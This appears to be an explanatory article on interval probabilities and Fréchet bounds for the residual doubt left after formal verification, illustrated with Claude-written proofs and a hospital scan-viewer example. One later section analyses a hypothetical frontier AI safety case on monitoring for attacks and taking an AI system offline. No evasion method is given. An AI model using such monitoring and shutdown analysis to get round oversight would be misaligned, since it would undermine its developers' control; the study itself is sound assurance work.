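# Interval probabilities for the doubt that remains in formally verified systems

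## What doubt is left after a proof, and how can a probability be an interval?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system has a stated property. Engineers describe the system in mathematical terms, write the property as a formula, and prove that the description implies the formula. A program then checks every step of the proof. The seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) and the CompCert compiler are well-known examples of formally verified systems.

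A proof of this kind removes much of the doubt about a system, but never all of it. The residual doubt is the doubt about the system's behaviour that remains once people have accepted the proof. Anyone deciding whether to install the system in an aircraft or a hospital will want to know how large this doubt is, and the usual answer is a precise probability, which is a single number. Interval probability, which many of its theorists call imprecise probability, uses two numbers, the smallest and largest probabilities that the available evidence allows. Engineers, statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether this is an improvement.

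### What a proof establishes

A proof that a program never crashes covers every input, including those nobody thought to try, while a million tests without a crash cover only the million inputs tested. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes this as the difference between the "for all" claims that proofs make and the "there exists" claims that tests make. A claim about all inputs is far stronger, but it is also more fragile, because one mistake in its foundations can invalidate all of it.

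The result is always conditional. If the real system behaves as its mathematical model does, the stated property holds for every input in the stated range.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic, working with the verification firm Theorem, published an unusually large example. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's language model, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on masses of generated inputs and check for crashes. It converted these tests automatically into formal specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, and Claude then wrote the proofs. They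 came to about 180 million lines, which no one is going to read. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took some 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

The proof assistant Rocq checked Claude's proofs with its kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects each inference, so a bad proof would have failed. The proven property is modest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library, and show that for any input under 64 MB the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

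According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic stresses that verified software can still contain errors, and that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its own proof. Keles divides what people still have to take on trust into the definitions, the models and the provers, so doubt can remain about any of the three.

### Errors in the proof tool

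A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. The dangerous ones make it accept a proof of something false. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a paper on AI agents that build verified checkers, reports such flaws in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Each flaw can make Verus accept a false statement as proved in an ordinary Rust package that doesn't bypass verification. Anthropic's project also used Verus, for a small Python interpreter written in Rust, but nothing suggests that the flaws affected that work.

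The usual defence against a bug in a proof checker is to run the proof through several checkers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines in the proof language Lean. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, but versions of its kernel exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community ran several independent checkers on the proof, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one. Those two proofs also need a checker, so the doubt shrinks but doesn't reach zero. For a carefully checked system, the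 proof tool is probably the smallest of the three worries.

### Errors in the specification

Specification error means that the property somebody proved is not the one people needed. Even if the proof is flawless and its conclusion true, the system can still do the wrong thing.

Anthropic's specifications cover only what the fuzz tests behind them check, so a decompression library could satisfy one and return garbage every time, as long as it didn't crash. A post at kirancodes.me discusses a version of the zlib compression software written in Lean, with a stronger theorem that for any data under one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. That rules out garbage, but on its own the theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged and saved no space.

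A subtler error is to write a specification that excludes inputs it should cover. A specification usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines what must then be true of the output. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), a study of how to grade machine-written specifications, used hand-made test cases to show that a specification can score perfectly on its postcondition while its precondition excludes every input the task requires. Any program meets such a specification on those inputs, because the specification places no requirement on the output there.

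The worry grows when language models write the specifications too. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on requirements paired with faulty C programs. Because the programs are wrong, verification against a faithful specification should fail. GPT-5.5 wrote many more specifications that the checking software could read than the other two models did, and these failed verification at the highest rate, which looks like success. Yet the study classed only about a third of them as correct, because many had failed for the wrong reasons, and the model's final score was only slightly better than the others'. At least on this one test, a model that was much better at writing specifications the software could read was only a little better at capturing what the requirements meant.

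*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reaches a similar view from the engineering side. Once machines check the code, the proofs and the solvers, trust depends on the specifications, and nobody can prove that those are adequate. In its words, zero trust "moves trust; it does not remove it." People can still make the remaining judgement easier. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) proposes that an AI agent deliver, along with each proof, a restatement of the specification in simpler vocabulary, and that the proof checker confirm that the original implies the restatement. The restatement is then no stronger than what the agent proved, so if it is good enough for the purpose, the original is too.

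### Errors in the model

Model error means that the mathematical model in the proof misdescribes the real system or its surroundings. A proof about software can have this error because software runs on a physical machine, whereas a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would concern only mathematical objects.

Anthropic's proofs treat each program as a single-threaded static binary, a self-contained file that does one thing at a time. The program runs with a fixed amount of memory on a RISC-V processor (RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions), under a mathematical description of how Linux behaves. Most servers and phones use other processors, and the proofs do not cover the different instructions that the same library compiles to on those. Working on compiled code does remove one large source of error because, as Keles observes, nobody has to trust the compiler or write down the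 meaning of C. But the descriptions of the machine and of Linux processes still need checking by other means.

For the machine there is at least an agreed reference. The Ethereum Foundation lists what one verification project takes on trust, and calls the standard formal description of RISC-V "the ultimate source of truth". A chip that departs from that description can break any proof that relies on the description. The list also includes Lean's runtime, the support code underneath every running Lean program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that a Claude agent ran the verified zlib compression code 105 million times with testing tools that look for memory errors. The agent found no memory errors in the verified part, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs cover, one of them in the runtime.

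Sometimes doubt remains because the system that runs may differ from the one in the proof. FlashProve, another Anthropic prototype, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model gave a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and working code, and that its developers do not promise that the three agree. The checker for everyday use is written in C++, and it matched the slow Lean checker on every test proof. This is good evidence that the two checkers agree, but it covers only the proofs that were tested.

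*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers, in three verified systems. A mailing-list post by Faria (2017), *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes the paper's remark that all of these bugs were in the specifications, the connecting code and the auxiliary tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

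### A false conclusion is a different event from a harm

A hospital might view scans with a program whose image decoder has been proved never to crash, and use a second program to restart the viewer within a second of any crash, so that crashes don't affect the staff. If the decoder crashes because the computer runs short of memory in a way the proof's model left out, the proof's conclusion is false, but no one is harmed. If the viewer instead shows a scan mirrored left to right and a surgeon prepares to operate on the wrong side, a patient is in danger even though the decoder hasn't crashed and the proof's conclusion is still true.

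An error in the proof tool or the model can make the conclusion false. A specification error doesn't make the conclusion false, but it can allow harm that the conclusion doesn't rule out. РБК-Украина's list of the bugs that Claude found in the 123 libraries includes a logic error that let users get around a restriction on loading files. An attacker can exploit that type of flaw without crashing anything.

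A probability of "failure" for a verified system means little unless we specify which event counts as failure. For example, an estimate of 0.001 for the probability of a crash may be sound but tell us nothing about the risk of mirrored scans.

### A number, a word or a range

Keles wants every discussion of a verified system to come with a list of caveats about what people trust, what the proof covers and what it leaves out. A reader learns from such a list where the doubt lies, but not how large it is. There are three common ways to report its size.

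An engineer can give a single subjective probability, such as 0.02 that the viewer crashes in its next session. This number is easy to compare with others and to use in calculating expected cost, but it does not show whether it came from years of records or from a guess. A verbal rating such as "high confidence" is quicker to agree on, but nobody can multiply it by a cost, and different readers may interpret it differently. The engineer can also give an interval, such as a crash probability between 0 and 0.05. Its width shows how far the evidence settles the matter. The engineer then has to defend two numbers, and the decision-maker has to work with a range of expected costs. There is some dispute over whether an interval is really more candid.

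### Lower and upper probability

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that the available evidence allows for it, and the upper probability is the largest. Behind both stands a set of probability distributions, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. This is the credal set, and it represents a state of belief: every distribution in it is compatible with the evidence, and every distribution outside it is not. Theorists usually take the set to be closed and convex. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member, and closed means that the set includes its own boundary. Writing K for the credal set, L for lower and U for upper probability,

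L(A) = the minimum of p(A) over all p in K

U(A) = the maximum of p(A) over all p in K

The hospital viewer is a small enough case to check by hand. Suppose the next session ends in exactly one of three ways: the right picture, a crash, or a wrong picture. Suppose also that the evidence supports only two judgements: the right picture has a probability of at least 0.90, and a wrong picture is at least as probable as a crash, because the proof covers crashes and nothing covers wrong pictures. If c is the probability of a crash and w is the probability of a wrong picture, then c is at least 0, w is at least c, and c + w is at most 0.10.

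On a graph with axes c and w, these conditions mark out a triangle, which is the credal set. Its corners, written (c, w), are (0, 0), (0, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.05). Only the corners matter for the bounds, because every other point in the triangle is a weighted average of the three. The probability that such a point gives to any event is the same weighted average of the corners' probabilities, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them.

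| Event | Corner 1 | Corner 2 | Corner 3 | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right picture | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Wrong picture | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| No crash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Crash or wrong picture | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The table illustrates a general rule, that the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its negation:

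U(A) = 1 − L(not A)

For a crash this gives 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which matches the table. The rule holds because p(A) and p(not A) add up to 1 in each distribution, so the distribution that makes an event most probable also makes its negation least probable. Either the lower bounds or the upper bounds of all events are therefore enough, since subtraction gives the others.

However, the bounds do not add the way ordinary probabilities do. A crash and a wrong picture cannot happen in the same session, and their upper probabilities are 0.05 and 0.10. The upper probability that one or the other happens is 0.10 rather than the sum, 0.15, because no single distribution in the triangle puts both at their maximum.

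The intervals also contain less information than the credal set. For example, a distribution that gives 0.95 to the right picture, 0.05 to a crash and 0 to a wrong picture fits inside every interval in the table, but it violates the judgement that a wrong picture is at least as probable as a crash. Keeping only the intervals loses that judgement, which the hospital might need to decide which problem to work on first.

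If the credal set contains a single distribution, the lower and upper probabilities of every event are equal, so precise probability is a special case. If the evidence rules out nothing, the set contains every distribution, and each event that is neither certain nor impossible gets the vacuous interval, from 0 to 1. This is different from a probability of 0.5. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times and seen heads half the time has good grounds for giving heads a probability of 0.5, while someone who knows nothing about the coin has grounds only for the interval from 0 to 1.

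A state of belief can put narrow bounds on the probability of one event and be vacuous about another. Suppose the hospital had only the proof and enough evidence about the tool and the model to cap the probability of a crash at 0.05. The interval for a crash would be 0 to 0.05, but the interval for a wrong picture would be the vacuous one, 0 to 1, because nothing in the proof bears on it. A good proof of the wrong property leaves roughly this situation, with tight bounds on the probability that its conclusion is true and none on the probability that somebody gets hurt.

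The philosopher Isaac Levi developed the idea of a credal set as a state of belief, most fully in a 1980 book, and the statistician Peter Walley worked out the general theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Walley interpreted the bounds as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays one euro if the viewer shows the right picture. The lower probability, 0.90, is the highest price at which a person with this evidence is sure to buy the ticket, and the upper probability, 1.00, is the lowest price at which the same person is sure to sell it. At 0.95 they need not do either. A person with a precise probability has one fair price, at which they are willing to buy or sell.

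### Confidence intervals and expert ranges

A confidence interval looks much like an interval probability, but it depends on repeated trials under the same conditions. Suppose the hospital runs the decoder on 300 randomly drawn scans and sees no crash. A standard calculation puts the 95% upper limit on the crash rate at just under 1%. The 95% describes the method: if the true rate were above that limit, 300 scans without a crash would occur less than 5 times in 100. Nobody can run repeated trials of whether the specification captures what surgeons need, but an interval probability can still apply to that question. Its ends have no confidence level attached, since they mark the limits of what the evidence allows. Trial data can help set those ends, but only with a further argument that the trials resemble future use.

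A spread of expert opinions differs from an interval probability. Suppose three engineers put the probability of a wrong picture at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The range from 0.01 to 0.03 describes their opinions, and it becomes an interval probability only when someone weighs the evidence and rules out values outside it. The evidence may not justify doing so. If the three engineers trained in the same place and overlooked the same thing, the evidence allows values well above 0.03. Experts' estimates can also vary widely because some of them never read the test records, and the evidence may then support a much narrower interval than their range. A single engineer can also hold an interval, such as 0 to 0.10, because the records don't narrow it further.

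## How are separate doubts added up when their dependence is unknown?

An engineer who has judged the proof tool, the specification and the model separately still has to combine the results, because the hospital wants to know how likely it is that anything is wrong. The usual method is to multiply the probabilities. If the tool is right with probability 0.999, the specification with probability 0.95 and the model with probability 0.90, this gives a probability of 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.854, that all three are right.

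Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change the probability of the others. This is doubtful for a verified system, because the same few people often write both the specification and the model. If they have misunderstood how surgeons use the viewer, they may well get both wrong. A fixed budget can have the opposite effect, since time spent checking the specification leaves less for checking the model. Engineers rarely have data on which effect is stronger.

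Fréchet bounds are the tightest limits on the probability of a combination of events when we know nothing about how the events depend on each other. Maurice Fréchet derived them in 1935, though the idea was already implicit in George Boole's work of 1854.

### Limits for "at least one of these is wrong"

Let A be the event that the specification is wrong and B the event that the model is wrong. The probability that at least one of them is wrong is

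P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction is there because the sum counts the cases where both are wrong twice. If we know P(A) and P(B), the only unknown is this overlap. It can't be less than 0, so P(A or B) is at most the sum of the two probabilities. It also can't be larger than the smaller of the two, so P(A or B) is at least the larger one:

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

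No tighter limits are possible, as an example with 1,000 equally likely situations shows. The specification is wrong in 50 of them and the model is wrong in 100. If the 50 all lie among the 100, something is wrong in 100 situations. If the two groups don't overlap, something is wrong in 150. The separate probabilities are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case we are in.

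The argument extends to any number of doubts, one at a time. For doubts d1 to dn,

max(d1, …, dn) ≤ P(at least one is wrong) ≤ min(1, d1 + … + dn)

### Limits for "all of these hold"

"All of these hold" is the opposite of "at least one of these is wrong", so we get its limits by subtracting from 1. Writing c for confidence, with c = 1 − d for each item,

max(0, 1 − (d1 + … + dn)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(c1, …, cn)

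People who write assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe, call the lower limit the "sum of doubts" rule. The doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about everything it rests on. If confidence in two premises is 0.95 and 0.90, the doubts are 0.05 and 0.10, and confidence in the conclusion is at least 0.85. It may be higher because a conclusion can be true even when something in the argument for it is false. For example, a program can be correct even if the proof of its correctness has a gap.

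The same formulas work when each doubt is itself an interval. Raising any one doubt never lowers either limit on the probability that at least one claim is wrong, so the lower ends of the intervals give the lower limit and the upper ends give the upper limit.

### An illustrative example with three doubts

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the engineer puts the probability of being wrong between 0 and 0.001 for the proof tool, between 0.005 and 0.05 for the specification, and between 0.01 and 0.10 for the model.

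Without any assumption about dependence, the probability that at least one is wrong lies between the largest lower end, 0.010, and the sum of the upper ends, 0.151. With independence, the lower limit is 1 − (1 × 0.995 × 0.99) = 0.015 and the upper limit is 1 − (0.999 × 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.146. An engineer who prefers a precise probability might take the midpoints, 0.0005, 0.0275 and 0.055, and assume independence, which gives 0.081.

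| Assumption | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| None about dependence | 0.010 | 0.151 |
| Independence | 0.015 | 0.146 |
| Midpoints and independence | 0.081 | 0.081 |

Assuming independence changes each end of the interval by only about 0.005. Adding the upper ends overestimates the combined doubt only by counting double errors twice, and these are very rare under independence. The most likely pair, a wrong specification and a wrong model, has a probability of at most 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. In general, if all the doubts are small, the result under independence is close to their sum.

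The width of the result comes almost entirely from the inputs. If the engineer ran more tests on real hospital machines and cut the upper limit for model error from 0.10 to 0.02, the overall upper limit would fall from 0.151 to 0.071 without any assumption about dependence. Proving that the errors are independent would lower it only from 0.151 to 0.146, and removing all doubt about the proof tool would lower it only to 0.150.

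Dependence affects the lower end of the interval more than the upper end. If the engineer knew that the three probabilities were exactly 0.001, 0.05 and 0.10, the interval would run from 0.100 to 0.151, and all of its width would come from not knowing the dependence. Independence gives 0.146, near the top of that range. The total is lower if the errors tend to occur together, and at most 0.005 higher if they tend to occur separately. Ignoring dependence therefore makes little difference to a hospital that mainly wants to know the worst case.

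Nothing in the engineer's judgement favours the middle of an interval, so the midpoint result is less informative than it looks. People often think about small probabilities in powers of ten, and on that scale the centre of 0.01 to 0.10 is about 0.032 instead of 0.055. Doing the same for the specification, and ignoring the tool, gives a total of 0.047. Two reasonable ways of picking a central number therefore give 0.047 and 0.081 from the same evidence.

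Partial knowledge about dependence can narrow the interval. Suppose the engineer is sure that finding some of the items correct would never make the others less likely to be correct, perhaps because careful teams tend to be careful about everything. Then the probability that all three are correct is at least the product of their separate probabilities, so the upper limit falls to 0.146, while the lower limit stays at 0.010. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reviews methods for working with incomplete information about dependence.

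### Dependence between checks that back each other up

Independence matters far more when an argument relies on several checks and fails only if all of them fail. Suppose we run a faulty proof through two proof checkers, each with a probability of 0.001 of accepting it. If the checkers are independent, the probability that both accept it is one in a million. If we assume nothing about their dependence, the probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.001, reaching 0.001 if each checker accepts the proof whenever the other does.

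With no assumption about dependence, the upper limit is then a thousand times the result for independent checkers, and the second checker doesn't lower it. Checkers written in different programming languages can still share a bug if both teams misread the same rule of the logic.

The total for the hospital still hardly changes, because the proof tool contributes at most 0.001 to a limit of 0.151. It would change a lot if the hospital relied on two checks to reduce its largest doubt. For instance, the hospital might have two groups review the model, then multiply their separate chances of missing an error to get the chance that both miss it. If each chance is 0.3, the product is 0.09, but the Fréchet upper limit is 0.3, and two groups with the same training might come close to that limit.

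### Different formulas for different kinds of argument

An assurance case usually has many more than three parts. Its main claim rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims and finally on evidence. A step can also have a side-claim, which records the conditions under which the step is legitimate. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a way to calculate confidence step by step from the evidence up to the main claim. Confidence here means a subjective probability that a claim is true. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging assurance cases, reviewers must accept the logic and deal with all serious objections before they calculate confidence.

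In earlier work the two authors used the sum of doubts and the product of confidences. They no longer recommend either for general use, although both remain right for some steps. One reason is that the calculated confidence falls as the argument grows. With 50 pieces of evidence at 99% confidence each, the sum of doubts gives 50% confidence in the top-level claim and the product gives about 61%. With 100 pieces, the sum of doubts gives 0% and the product about 37%. A case that spells out more of its assumptions therefore tends to score worse than a less detailed one.

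The other reason is that neither rule accounts for why a step has several subclaims. Suppose engineers claim that a program contains no unreachable code (code that normal operation never runs, which can be dangerous if a fault activates it). Testing gives them 95% confidence in the claim. They then add a static analysis, which examines the program without running it and gives 90% confidence in the same claim. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, their confidence falls from 95% to 85%, even though they have more evidence than before. The rule treats the step as if both pieces of evidence had to be right, when either would support the claim.

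Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use a different formula for each relation between subclaims. They think of doubt as a set of concerns, which are situations where the claim would be false, and ask how many of these the subclaims eliminate together. Their report compares the formulas on three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| Rule | Relation between the subclaims | Formula | Result |
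|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All needed, dependence unknown | 1 − (d1 + d2 + d3) | 0.55 |
| Product | All needed, independent | c1 × c2 × c3 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | Each builds on the ones before | c1 × P(c2 given c1) × P(c3 given c1 and c2) | 0.761 |
| Averaging | Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | (c1 + c2 + c3) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Partitioned | Separate shares of unequal weight | w1 × c1 + w2 × c2 + w3 × c3 | 0.865 |
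| Containment | One covers everything the others cover | max(c1, c2, c3) | 0.90 |
| Diversity | All address the same concerns, in independent ways | 1 − d1 × d2 × d3 | 0.997 |

The cumulative row uses conditional probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95, and the partitioned row uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The report's printed formula for the partitioned row swaps the last two confidences and adds up to 0.86. The weights in their proper order give the 0.865 in the table. In the averaging and partitioned rows, each confidence refers only to that subclaim's share of the concerns.

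For the unreachable code, the diversity formula multiplies the doubts, 0.05 × 0.10, which gives 99.5% confidence. This assumes that testing and static analysis fail independently, and the two authors warn that the formula is less accurate when they don't. For two subclaims at 49% each, it gives 74%, but if their dependence is unknown, the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, the Fréchet bounds for "at least one of these holds".

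The partitioned formula suits a system with separate hazards. In the report's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another, and 10% from everything else. Confidence that the engineers have dealt with each is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, so the average weighted by risk is 90.5%. Multiplying this by 99% confidence in the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete gives 89.6%.

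Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim can mislead when the side-claim is about independence. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence that testing and static analysis are diverse enough, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get about 89.5%. But testing alone gave 95%, and would still do so if the two methods shared a weakness. The multiplication treats a failure of independence as if it destroyed both pieces of evidence. The containment formula gives 95% without assuming independence, which is the better lower limit in this example.

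The formulas that give results from 0.55 to 0.997 don't all describe the same event. The probability that all three subclaims hold has Fréchet bounds of 0.55 and 0.80. The sum of doubts, the product and the cumulative formula all give results within these bounds, so any disagreement among them comes from dependence. The probability that at least one subclaim holds has bounds of 0.90 and 1, which contain the results for containment and diversity. The averaging and partitioned results lie outside both ranges because they measure the share of concerns that the subclaims eliminate when each deals with its own part. Most of the spread therefore comes from deciding how the subclaims support the conclusion, and an interval for dependence can't correct a mistake in that decision.

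The sum of doubts fairly clearly applies to a formally verified system, because the argument needs a sound proof tool, the right specification and an accurate model together. Multiplying the three upper doubts, as the diversity formula does, would give 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.10, or five in a million. That is the probability that all three are wrong together if they are independent, but one wrong item is enough to break the argument. The objection that the sum of doubts leaves too little confidence also matters little when there are only three doubts and all are small.

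Bloomfield and Rushby don't always keep the distinction clear in their examples. In an argument that a program is correct because it passed its tests, they assume 99% confidence in the specification, 97% in the tests, and 92% in the test oracle (the procedure that decides whether a test has passed). They average these to get 96%. But the probability that all three hold is between 88% and 92%, so 96% only makes sense if the program may well be correct even when part of the argument fails. They acknowledge that averaging ignores how these subclaims depend on each other, and go on to model the dependence directly.

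Their report also shows how to turn doubt about an argument into risk. If P is the probability that the argument is correct, then the overall risk is

R = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk without the argument)

Suppose the hospital puts the yearly probability of a harmful failure at 0.0001 if the verification argument is correct and 0.01 without the argument. The doubt of 0.010 to 0.151 then gives a yearly risk between about 0.0002 and 0.0016. Most of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, even though that is fairly unlikely.

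### A safety case that gives both 0 and 21.8%

The difference between the rules is much larger when the doubts are large. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied an earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to a hypothetical safety case for an advanced AI system. (A safety case is the same thing as an assurance case.) One part of it claims that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the system offline. It rests on three subclaims:

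- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

The confidences in these subclaims, 48%, 81% and 56%, were not measured. The paper assumes, "for the sake of illustration", that the evidence supports the subclaims with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Each subclaim also has a side-claim, for example that a test of the shutdown procedure resembles a real emergency. Multiplying the three probabilities by the confidences in their side-claims, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, gives 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56. The team also had 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini act as forecasting experts, but used them to rate objections to the safety case, not to produce these figures.

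The doubts are 0.52, 0.19 and 0.44, which add up to 1.15. Subtracting this from 1 gives a negative number, so the sum of doubts rule puts the confidence at 0. This is the lower end of an interval whose upper end is 0.48, the smallest of the three confidences, so it doesn't mean the plan is certain to fail. A confidence of 0 is possible because, with doubts this large, at least one of the subclaims could be false in every situation.

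Multiplying the three confidences gives 0.218, which Bloomfield and Rushby report as 21.8% when they return to the example. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives a rounded product of 0.2, which also includes a side-claim that the three activities follow each other without delay.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exact in this case, even if the steps are not independent. By the chain rule of probability, the probability that all three steps succeed is the probability of detection, times the probability of the update given detection, times the probability of removal given both. The later subclaims are already defined conditionally, since they only make sense once an attack has been detected or the safety claim has become false. Multiplying is therefore correct if 81% and 56% are the probabilities of success after the earlier steps have succeeded.

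The 21.8% is valid only if each of the expert's figures is conditional on the earlier steps having worked. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and team may support all three activities, so an expert asked about the shutdown in general might give a different answer from one told that monitoring and the update had just worked. If the figures are not conditional, the result could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.48. The 21.8% is also the probability that every step finishes on schedule. The seven-day claim could still be true if detection took two days and the update only three, so 21.8% is a lower limit on the probability of that claim, given the side-claim that there are no delays between steps.

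The sum of the separate doubts is an upper bound on the total doubt, however the errors depend on each other. The safety case paper wrongly says that adding them assumes independence. The sum is exact when no two errors ever occur together, and errors with probabilities above 0 cannot be independent in that case.

The two rules give much closer results when confidence is high. Barrett and colleagues calculated that, for an overall confidence of 95%, each of the seven items in the fragment would need a confidence of 99.286% under the sum of doubts and 99.270% under the product. Either figure is a severe requirement for claims about how a company will behave in an emergency, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case.

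### Credal networks for partly known dependence

An engineer can describe the sources of dependence, a middle course between assuming independence and assuming nothing. A Bayesian network does this with a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. Bloomfield and Rushby use such a network for their testing example, where an error in the specification affects both the program and the test oracle. They admit that its probabilities were "plucked from the air" and value the exercise mainly because it makes people think about how the subclaims are related.

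A credal network has the same kind of diagram, but the engineer can fill its tables with credal sets, such as intervals, in place of single probabilities. For the hospital viewer, a shared cause might be that the engineers misunderstood how surgeons work. Suppose, again for illustration, that this has a probability between 0 and 0.10, and that the other ranges depend on it:

| | Engineers understood | Engineers misunderstood |
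|---|---|---|
| Specification wrong | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.10 to 0.32 |
| Model wrong | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.20 to 0.55 |

The specification's overall probability of being wrong is then between 0.005 and 0.05, and the model's is between 0.01 and 0.10, as in the earlier example. The engineer also assumes that specification and model errors are independent once we know whether the misunderstanding happened, and that errors in the proof tool are independent of everything else.

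The probability of at least one error is highest when every range takes its highest value. If the engineers understood, the specification or the model is wrong with probability 1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 0.069, and if they misunderstood, with probability 1 − (0.68 × 0.45) = 0.694. Weighting these by 0.90 and 0.10 gives 0.1315, and including the proof tool raises it to 0.132. The lowest probability is 0.015, when there is no misunderstanding. The interval is therefore 0.015 to 0.132, compared with 0.010 to 0.151 when nothing is assumed about dependence. The shared cause lowers the upper limit because it makes the two errors more likely to occur together, and errors that occur together count only once toward the probability of at least one error.

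This small network has six ranges, so a computer only needs to try 64 combinations of their ends. Trying only these is enough because, as *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) explains, the extreme values always occur at a corner of the network's overall credal set. But the number of possible corners grows very quickly. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) describes a small network with 4^18 potential corners, or about 69 billion. For a network of three-valued variables, it gives 3^69, more than 10^32.

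Fast algorithms for finding exact bounds probably exist only for special cases. One is a polytree whose variables are all yes-or-no questions, where an algorithm called 2U finds the bounds quickly. A polytree is a network with at most one route between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. With more than two values per variable, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for simple trees whose variables have at most three values, although some predictions in chain-like networks remain easy. For networks in general, *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) places the problem in a class believed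 to be harder still.

A shared cause creates a loop, so the network is no longer in the easy class. In the hospital example, the misunderstanding affects both the specification and the model, and both affect whether anything is wrong. The same 2012 paper gives a partial solution for yes-or-no variables. If the engineer uses precise probabilities inside the loops and credal sets only elsewhere, and the pieces connect like a polytree, the calculation is about as hard as for an ordinary Bayesian network. However, the engineer must then give single numbers for the probabilities that describe the dependence.

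For a handful of doubts, the amount of computing doesn't matter, and filling in the tables is harder. The hospital's engineer had to supply six ranges instead of three, including the probability that the model is wrong if the team misunderstood the surgeons. Few teams have records that would help them estimate that probability.

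## How far can failure-free operation narrow the bounds?

Records of how a system behaves in use are easier to get. A hospital that installs the verified viewer can count the scans it opens. If a year passes without a failure, the remaining doubt should shrink by an amount that depends on what the hospital believed beforehand.

Engineers count failure-free operation in demands, which are occasions when the system has to act, such as a request to open a scan. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on the next one. Because this probability isn't known exactly, a Bayesian assessor starts with a distribution over its possible values, called the prior, and updates it with test results to get the posterior. If the demands are independent, each success multiplies the weight on a value p by 1 − p, and the assessor then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Before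 rescaling, each success halves the weight on 0.5 but barely changes the weight on 0.0001.

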